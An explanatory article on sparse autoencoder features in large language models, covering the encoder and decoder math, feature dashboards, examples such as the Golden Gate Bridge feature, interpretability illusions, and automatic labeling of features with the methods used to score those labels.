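# Sparse dictionary features in large language models: attribution, feature dashboards and steering

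## Dictionary features and the weights that the tools use

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers that are hard for a person to interpret directly. A sparse dictionary is a separately trained network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts from a very large set. Researchers call these parts features, and many have a recognisable subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one feature active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another active on code with security vulnerabilities.

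Three kinds of tools rely on dictionary features. Dashboards show what text activates a feature and which words it makes more likely. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Steering changes what the model writes by changing a feature's value while the model runs. All three calculate with the dictionary's weights, which can only be interpreted together with the model they describe.

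### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the small models of the early experiments) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. People usually call the MLP's units the model's neurons.

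The attention and MLP blocks in a transformer layer each read the vector at a position and add their output to it, rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, we can calculate how much any single component contributed to it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score for each possible next token, which the model then turns into probabilities. If a component adds a vector pointing the same way as the column for "cold", the logit for "cold" goes up. The model also rescales the stream before this multiplication, and the scale depends on everything in the stream. The Bau Lab, in an explanation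 of these sums, advises ignoring the rescaling when building intuition. Methods that need exact sums hold the scale fixed instead.

### Why single neurons seemed to mix meanings

Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret because they are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires for Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

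The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too. If each feature is absent from most text, features are rarely active together, and the benefit of representing more of them may outweigh the interference.

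Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. They called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

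A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts the right token when that feature appears and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. Some researchers have recently questioned the hypothesis on broader grounds. The dictionary method can still work even if much of this doubt is justified, since in practice it needs the model's activity to lie close to a sum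 of a few directions. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Finding such directions is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning. It requires recovering a long list of feature values from a much shorter vector, which is possible only because most of the values are zero. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), over more powerful algorithms, partly because an SAE can handle very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use.

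In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for which they trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In October, Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

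### The sparse autoencoder

Write x for the model's activity at one token, typically the residual stream at one chosen layer. The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is the feature's encoder vector and b_i is a single number, the bias. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction d_i and adds these directions up in proportion to the activations, together with a fixed vector b_dec:

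x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

Whatever the sum fails to match is the reconstruction error:

e = x − x̂

A dictionary has many more features than x has entries, but almost all activations are zero on any one token. The average number of nonzero activations per token is called L0. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features, and L0 was below 300 in all three.

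Nobody labels the features in advance. Training adjusts all the weights, over a large sample of the model's activity, so as to make one quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with every active feature and is weighted by the coefficient λ. Raising λ reduces the number of active features, which makes the description of each token easier to read but the reconstruction of x less accurate. The penalty includes the length ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every f_i and stretching every d_i to match, without changing the reconstruction.

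The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it pushes even the right activations below the values that would reconstruct x best. Two common variants avoid this. The JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty depends only on the number of active features. The TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

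The error can be large. The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activity accounted for at least 65% of its variance, so up to 35% may be left unexplained by the features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity with the output of a dictionary with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from removing the activity altogether. The comparison by computation is the better guide, because removing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor dictionary scores well on the other measure. Since x = x̂ + e holds exactly, a tool can keep the error as a separate term and lose none of the original activity.

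### A worked example

In a small example, a model's activity x has two entries, the dictionary has three features, and b_dec = 0. At one token, x = (2.7, 0.6).

| Feature | Encoder w | Bias b | Decoder d | w · x + b | Activation f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | −0.4 | (1, 0) | 2.7 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | −1.35 + 0.6 = −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.2, 1) | −0.14 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.54 + 0.6 − 0.14 = 1 | 1 |

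Features 1 and 3 are active and feature 2 is not. The reconstruction is

x̂ = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

and the error is e = (2.7, 0.6) − (2.6, 0.8) = (0.1, −0.2).

This example shows the training trade-off between squared error and the penalty. The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the penalty is 3λ, since all three directions have length 1 and the activations add up to 3. If feature 3 were missing and feature 1 stayed at 2, the reconstruction would be (2, 0), the squared error would rise to 0.85, and the penalty would fall to 2λ. Including feature 3 therefore lowers the total loss on this token as long as λ is below 0.8.

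### The encoder detects, the decoder writes

Feature 1 reads with (1, −0.5) and writes with (1, 0). Cunningham and colleagues took the simpler approach of using one vector for both, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it. Sharing the weights also halved the memory and made it clear which vector to call the feature.

Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, and d3 overlaps with both d1 and d2. If the example used the decoder vectors as detectors, without biases, the activations would be 2.7, 0.6 and 2.1. All three features would be on, and their contributions would sum to (3.96, 2.28), which is far from x. The −0.5 in w1 corrects for this overlap. One unit of feature 3 adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activity, which would register as 0.6 of feature 1 along d1 but registers as only 0.2 along w1.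 An encoder vector can thus discount the contributions of overlapping features, which a decoder vector does not need to do.

More recent dictionaries let the two differ. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models, start each encoder as a copy of the decoder and then train the two separately. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how far apart such pairs end up, using the cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For dictionaries on Gemma-2-9B the average was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and on Llama-3.1-8B it was well below the Gemma values throughout. (In the worked example it is about 0.9 for each feature.)

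The difference between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors affects what the feature appears to mean. Liu and Deng compared encoder vectors with the vectors of input tokens, and decoder vectors with the columns of the unembedding, and counted how many features picked out a coherent group of tokens. In Llama's first layers, encoder vectors often picked out such a group, but decoder vectors almost never did. By the last layer, decoder vectors did so for more than half of the features, while encoder vectors had almost never done so since the first third of the model. Someone who looked only at decoder vectors would have dismissed many of the early features as meaningless.

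The tools use different weights. A dashboard runs the encoder over a large body of text to find what activates a feature, and multiplies the decoder vector d_i by the unembedding to list the tokens that the feature promotes. Attribution to an output multiplies the feature's activation, which the encoder computes, by the effect of a small step along d_i. The link between an earlier feature and a later one is measured by a virtual weight, which is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Steering adds or subtracts multiples of d_i, and needs the encoder only when the intervention depends on the feature's current value, for instance when replacing it with a chosen one.

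This division also limits what an experiment can prove. Ablating a feature, which means setting it to zero, removes f_i d_i from the residual stream. As Liu and Deng point out, this tests claims about what the feature writes, but not claims about what activates it.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes activity at one place in the model, but not the computation that leads from there to the next. There is usually at least one MLP between an earlier feature and a later one, and an MLP's response to a given change depends on the rest of its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by changing the training target. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes in the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, so its sparse sum can stand in for the MLP. The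 cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extends this to all the model's layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstructed output of an MLP is the sum of what all features at that layer and below write to it, and the reconstruction error is the difference between that sum and the MLP's actual output.

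## What a feature dashboard shows and how it is computed

Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at its dashboard. The dashboards in later tools are based on those Bricken and colleagues published, and the basic panels have changed little since.

### Top examples and banded examples

To build a dashboard, a program runs a corpus, a large collection of text, through the model up to the layer the dictionary describes. It applies the encoder at every token and records where each feature is active and how strongly. The corpus can differ from the model's training text. Templeton and colleagues took their examples for Claude 3 Sonnet from two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's own data.

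The program then keeps a small selection of examples for each feature, always including those with the highest activations, which show the feature most clearly. Bricken and colleagues warn, however, that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one in their top examples, and the others appear only at lower activations. They therefore divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 bands of equal width and drew random examples from each. Templeton and colleagues also sampled from evenly spaced bands.

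Suppose a feature's highest activation is 22 and each band is 2 wide. The reader sees as many examples with activations between 0 and 2 as between 20 and 22, even if the corpus contains a thousand times more of the weak ones. This sample helps the reader check whether the feature's meaning stays the same as the activation falls, but it poorly represents how the feature usually behaves, because most activations may be weak.

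### Density and the activation histogram

The activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Neuronpedia, a public website with dashboards for open models, lists a density of 0.003% for a Gemma-2-9B-IT feature that responds to the word "dashboard". The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 94 tokens.

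A dashboard may have no examples to show for a rarer feature. Of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 were never active in 100 million examples ("dead" features), and another 292 were active less than once in a million. Very common features can be just as hard to interpret. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes one in Gemma-2-2B that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear pattern.

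The histogram shows the number of activations at each strength. It is more useful when each activation is also labeled by whether the supposed concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could do this automatically for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because Arabic characters have their own range of character codes. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5.

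These percentages measure specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and the Arabic feature was not perfectly sensitive. For example, it was inactive on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where a different Arabic feature was active. A page of activating examples gives almost no information about sensitivity because it leaves out text where the feature was inactive.

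### Tokens that the feature promotes

The list of promoted tokens needs no corpus. Write u_t for the unembedding's column for token t. The feature's logit weight for that token is

d_i · u_t

Feature 3 in the earlier worked example has d = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the vocabulary includes these three tokens:

| Token | Column u | Calculation | Logit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 | 1.1 |
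| the | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 + 0 | 0.06 |
| hot | (−1, 0.25) | −0.6 + 0.2 | −0.4 |

The dashboard would list "cold" as promoted and "hot" as suppressed. When the feature is active, it adds its activation times these weights to the logits. At activation 1, it raises the logit of "cold" relative to "hot" by 1.5, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 4.5. At activation 2, the difference is 3 and the factor is about 20. The effect on relative probabilities grows much faster than the activation, so strong activations matter most for this direct effect.

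For the "dashboard" feature, the promoted tokens are all variants of the same word, led by " Dashboard" with a weight of 2.17. The suppressed tokens include "Jews", "wine" and " bite", with weights between −0.36 and −0.28. They have no obvious theme, and a reader should probably ignore them. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a study of GPT-2 small, reports that suppressed tokens are often uninterpretable.

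A list of promoted tokens can mislead even when it looks coherent, because it shows perhaps ten tokens out of tens of thousands. One GPT-2 feature promotes tokens in capitals generally, according to the histogram of all its logit weights, but its top tokens suggested only pairs of capital letters with a space in front. Another feature promotes tokens that do not begin with a space, which became apparent only when the researchers separated them from tokens that do. Some features mainly suppress a set of tokens, and a reader who looks only at the positive list will miss this.

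Bricken and colleagues list three ways logit weights could overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature may be active only where other features have already made its tokens very unlikely. The calculation may also approximate the model's final rescaling badly. To check, they ablated the Arabic feature, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, as expected from the weights. Their dashboards underline the tokens whose predictions changed in such ablations.

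### Why logit weights mean more in late layers

Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix measures only the feature's direct effect on the output. For a last-layer feature, this is close to the whole effect, because almost nothing lies between the feature and the unembedding. A feature in an earlier layer also affects the output through many later attention and MLP blocks, and these indirect effects may matter far more. For example, a feature that helps a later attention block find the right earlier word could be essential to the answer and still have a meaningless token list.

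Models may also represent the same thing differently at different depths. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the unembedding to intermediate layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable. It failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT Neo model families, and the paper also points to drift in the representation from layer to layer as a problem even where the technique appears to work.

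Liu and Deng's results for Llama fit this account, since coherent token lists are almost absent in the first layers and common in the last. In Gemma 2, however, coherent lists are common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again at the end. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, so an early feature that only recognises a word can appear to promote it. The "dashboard" feature, which is in layer 9, may be an example. Its token list doesn't show whether the feature predicts the word or registers that the word has just appeared.

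A coherent list is still good evidence that a feature has some effect on the output. Liu and Deng ablated 100 features with coherent lists in each layer they tested, on the prompt that activated each feature most. They paired each one with a feature that had no coherent list, matched for size and taken from the same layer. The features with coherent lists had the larger effect on the logit in 88% to 100% of pairs. Their median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Effects on other prompts are presumably smaller, since these prompts were chosen for the strongest activation.

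An incoherent list of tokens is weak evidence that a feature has no meaning. *Query Lens* also includes a feature's indirect effects through later parts of the model, and finds coherent tokens for some features that previously had none.

### Neighbouring features

Most dashboards also list the features whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of the feature shown. In the worked example, feature 3 has a cosine of 0.8 with feature 2 and 0.6 with feature 1, so feature 2 is its nearest neighbour. Neighbours often have related subjects, so they can help readers judge how narrow a feature is. If a feature for a city has neighbours for each of the city's districts, it probably does not cover the districts itself. But the cosine compares only decoder vectors, so two close neighbours may rarely be active together, and their encoders may respond to different text.

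Some interfaces extend this idea to a map of the whole dictionary. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) includes a searchable map of 16,384 Gemma features, with machine-written names for its clusters. Many of the features concern programming. A flat map is useful for browsing, but it has to distort many distances, so closeness on the map is weaker evidence that two features are related than their cosine similarity.

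### Finding a feature among millions

The easiest way to find a feature is to search the labels that language models have written for each one. This search is only as reliable as the labels, and it requires knowing what to search for.

The alternative is to run a prompt through the model and see which features are active. Templeton and colleagues mainly used this method. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was one for that bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks. From this prompt alone, any of these four might have been mistaken for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Some tools, such as the one introduced in the *sae-vis announcement post*, have a separate page that ranks features on a given prompt.

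The most active features often concern punctuation, grammar or other irrelevant details. To help remove these, researchers keep the features that are active on every prompt about the subject and discard those that are also active on similar prompts about something else. Templeton and colleagues used this method to study how Claude represents itself, asking the model questions about itself and dropping every feature that was also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. Features for robots, consciousness, emotions and ghosts remained. They caution that an active feature for dangerous AI does not mean that the model has bad intentions, since the model might use it when explaining that it is harmless.

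With enough examples, a simple classifier can do the filtering. Templeton and colleagues trained one on feature activations from secure and vulnerable code to find features that separate the two. The neighbours of a good feature are also worth checking, because they may fit the subject better. Even if every search fails, the model may still represent the concept, because the dictionary may have missed it.

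### Neuronpedia and newer interfaces

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in 2023, and it has become the main public collection of dashboards. As of October 2026, it held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. It covers models from GPT-2 small to recent ones such as Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, universities and individual researchers. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, either by the meaning of their labels or by running text through a model.

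A feature's page on Neuronpedia has the panels described above and a box for testing the feature on new text. Elsewhere on the site, users can steer models and draw attribution graphs, and programs can use the same functions through an API that opened in March 2024. The site now also hosts tools that do not depend on sparse dictionaries. Much of Neuronpedia's dashboard software is available separately as *SAEDashboard*, an open-source program that computes pages for features in batches and also supports cross-layer transcoders. Public access to such tools can end suddenly. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented the company's own interface for exploring features, which Goodfire had withdrawn by February 2026.

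Most dashboards start from a feature, but researchers usually have a concept in mind and need to find features that match it. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for Gemma-2-2B that starts from the concept. The user types a query, and the system suggests which layer to search by comparing the query with the feature labels in the dictionaries for all 26 layers. It then shows that layer's features on a map with the relevant regions highlighted. The user can test a candidate feature on new text to check what activates it, and steer the model with it to check what it does.

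*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a more specialized tool, SAEfarer, for models that sort text into categories, such as news articles into sports or business. It ranks features by how often the model makes a given mistake on the texts that activate them. Five doctoral students who tried it generally liked it but complained that the short snippets hid too much context. When a user copies a snippet into the test box, the feature may respond differently because words outside the snippet also affect its activation.

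### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 in the largest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries. These dictionaries describe the residual stream halfway through the model. Nearly all of the feature's top examples mention the bridge by name. In one, a traveller hopes to see it before sunset, and in another a writer mentions the large park next to it. The feature also activates, more weakly, for other monuments, similar bridges and related tourist attractions.

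To measure this change, Templeton and colleagues wrote a rubric for scoring how well a passage fits a proposed description of a feature. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, apply it to about 1,000 of the feature's activations from the dictionary's training text, and checked some examples by hand. The model rated all the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the description, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

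There are several possible reasons for the decline. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the bridge is the subject, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The dictionary may also have separated the feature imperfectly from others, or the description may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues did not determine which explanation is right, but they were not very worried about the weakest activations, because setting them to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

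They found sensitivity harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Korean, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. These results make it unlikely that the feature simply detects the English name.

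The feature's neighbours are consistent with the same interpretation. The nearest include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and features for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

The dashboard evidence for the bridge feature is about as good as such evidence gets, partly because Templeton and colleagues chose it and three other features for their straightforward interpretations. They say that the four are not representative. When they applied the rubric to randomly chosen features, those features were significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer, which is a lower standard than the one the bridge feature meets.

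### How examples can mislead

A feature's top examples can share a theme because of the corpus they were drawn from rather than because of the feature. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to show a clear meaning in each corpus, but a different one each time. In questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events, often beginning with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

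The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. When they also tested random directions, two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 27 of 33 directions, compared with 20 of 25 neurons and only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Finding a pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that it is more meaningful than a random one.

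Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so a different corpus gives a different cluster of similar sentences. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators found them far more readily than others.

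Sparse features are probably less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons because they are zero on most text. A neuron or a random direction has some value on every sentence, so it will always have a top ten. Banded examples provide a further check, as did the Wikipedia sentences for the bridge feature. Still, sparsity does not remove the problem. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model whose weights they had randomly shuffled, and many of its features responded neatly to a single token. They could make little sense of the rest, which suggests that the richer features of the real model reflect something it learned. A feature that responds to one word is much less informative about what the model learned. The practical remedy, which Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, is to look at examples from more than one corpus.

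A corpus can also lack text needed to interpret a feature. The examples for Claude 3 Sonnet included none of the human-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. One feature is active across a wide variety of such conversations, and Templeton and colleagues think it may be important to how the model represents its role as an assistant. But its dashboard shows job interviews, lines for game characters and other dialogue, so someone who saw only those examples would have little reason to connect the feature with the model's own behaviour.

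Short passages cause a similar gap. The Neuronpedia page for the "dashboard" feature uses passages of 128 tokens, although it lists a context size of 1,024 for the dictionary. A feature that becomes active only after several hundred tokens of text could not appear in those examples.

Even perfect examples show only what a feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function in the model. Perhaps more often, its function differs from what the examples suggest. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months. Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, not write about months as a reader would expect. They then found that the feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

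## Automatic labels for features and how accurate they are

One person would need about 280 years of full-time work to spend a minute on each feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Researchers therefore have a language model write a short description of each feature, called a label, from the material on its dashboard. A second model then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature is active.

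Automatic labeling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Just over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that labels for sparse features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

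### Writing the label

Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through the model and collected passages that activated each feature. They gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. The prompt includes a solved example with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the correct label, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

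The choice of passages affects the label. On average, sampling from the whole range of activations worked better than using only the strongest examples. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which had an accuracy of 0.80 on one test. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy" and had an accuracy of 0.95. For another feature, the strongest examples were plainly about food and leftovers, but the broader sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that did little better than chance.

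Researchers have since replaced GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 with newer models and given them more information about each feature. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5. The prompt contains the five contexts where the feature is strongest, five random contexts, the ten tokens the feature most promotes and the ten it most suppresses. It also gives the feature's layer, to help the model decide whether to rely more on the contexts or the tokens. Features that mainly affect the output get labels like "Say however". The model rates its confidence and may answer "Uninterpretable", which should reduce the number of invented patterns. Some researchers still use open models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote labels and tested the other's.

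Using a stronger model to write the labels may not improve them much. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as labels written by a person.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Suppose a feature has the label "words about snow". In the text "the snow was deep", its activations on the four words are 0, 8, 0 and 4.

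**Simulation** is the method Bills and colleagues used. A model reads the label and the text, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. If the model predicts 0, 8, 0 and 0, it has missed the activation on "deep", and the correlation is

40 / √(44 × 48) ≈ 0.87

The 40 is the sum of the products of the paired deviations from the two means, and the 44 and 48 are the sums of the squared deviations in each set.

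In **detection**, the model judges only whether a whole text activates the feature. It should answer yes to "the snow was deep" and no to "the train was late".

In **fuzzing**, a model sees text with particular tokens marked and judges whether the label fits them. It should accept "the «snow» was deep" and reject "the train «was» late".

Detection and fuzzing both produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers usually score by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts. If the model accepts 8 of 10 active texts and rejects 7 of 10 inactive ones, the score is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues found that the median label for a large Gemma 2 9B dictionary scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both.

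Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The same label can score very differently under different methods. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It was specific enough to identify the right words once they were marked, but too vague to identify the sentences in which those words activate the feature. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating model had to predict which part of each address was active. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method.

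### What labels cost

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, had earlier estimated $1,300 for 1.5 million features with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for previous methods. By either estimate, a label costs less than a tenth of a cent to write, but more to test. The table gives the cost of testing one label on 100 texts at 2024 prices.

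| Method | Tokens read | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 0.7 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 3.6 cents | 31.5 cents |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 19 cents | $2.19 |

At these rates, using Llama to fuzz every feature in a dictionary of 34 million would cost about $230,000. Actual projects can cost more per feature than the estimates. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, or roughly nine cents per feature, with $45 of the total going to scoring.

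### How much a high score proves

A scoring model can sometimes get the right answer without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for a GPT-2 small dictionary. The software had placed marks on active and inactive texts by different rules, so inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and active texts 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that counted the marks and ignored the label and the words. Given the number of marks in the inactive texts, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. A version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

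The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that marks followed the same pattern on both kinds of text, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score hardly changed. Chen also didn't find that the clues had caused features or dictionaries to be misranked. Still, a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the label can beat it.

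A useful check is to repeat the test with labels shuffled between features. In Chen's simulation test on passages cut at random positions, Llama 3.1 8B achieved a correlation of 0.194 when given the right labels and 0.019 when given shuffled ones. The labels clearly helped, although the predictions were still poor.

Inactive texts can also make a test too easy. If a feature responds to "bank" only in the financial sense, a random inactive text will rarely contain "bank", so the test doesn't show whether the label should mention finance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder inactive texts from places where a feature with a similar decoder vector is active.

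A low score may be the fault of the label or of the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these cases apart. The tool compares labels from three models on three scoring methods. A researcher sorts a sample of features into five categories, and a classifier then sorts the rest. One category is for features with good labels. Two are for features whose labels missed a shared word form or a shared context, where a new label could help. The last two are for features that are active on unrelated texts, or that divide a concept with another feature at no sensible boundary, which no label can fix.

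Even a correct label does not show that a feature plays a role in the model's computation. Chen cites two studies from 2026 in which dictionaries trained on random networks, or built with random feature directions, scored close to ordinary ones.

### Specificity, sensitivity and effect on output

A single score can conflate a feature's specificity (whether it is active only on its concept) with its sensitivity (whether it is active whenever the concept appears). None of the three tests above measures the feature's effect on the output.

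Suppose a collection of 40,000 texts includes 40 about snow, and a feature is active on 10 of those and on nothing else. The feature has perfect specificity but only 25% sensitivity. A detection test with the 10 active texts and 10 random inactive ones will probably give the label "snow" a perfect score, because the random texts are unlikely to include any of the other 30 about snow.

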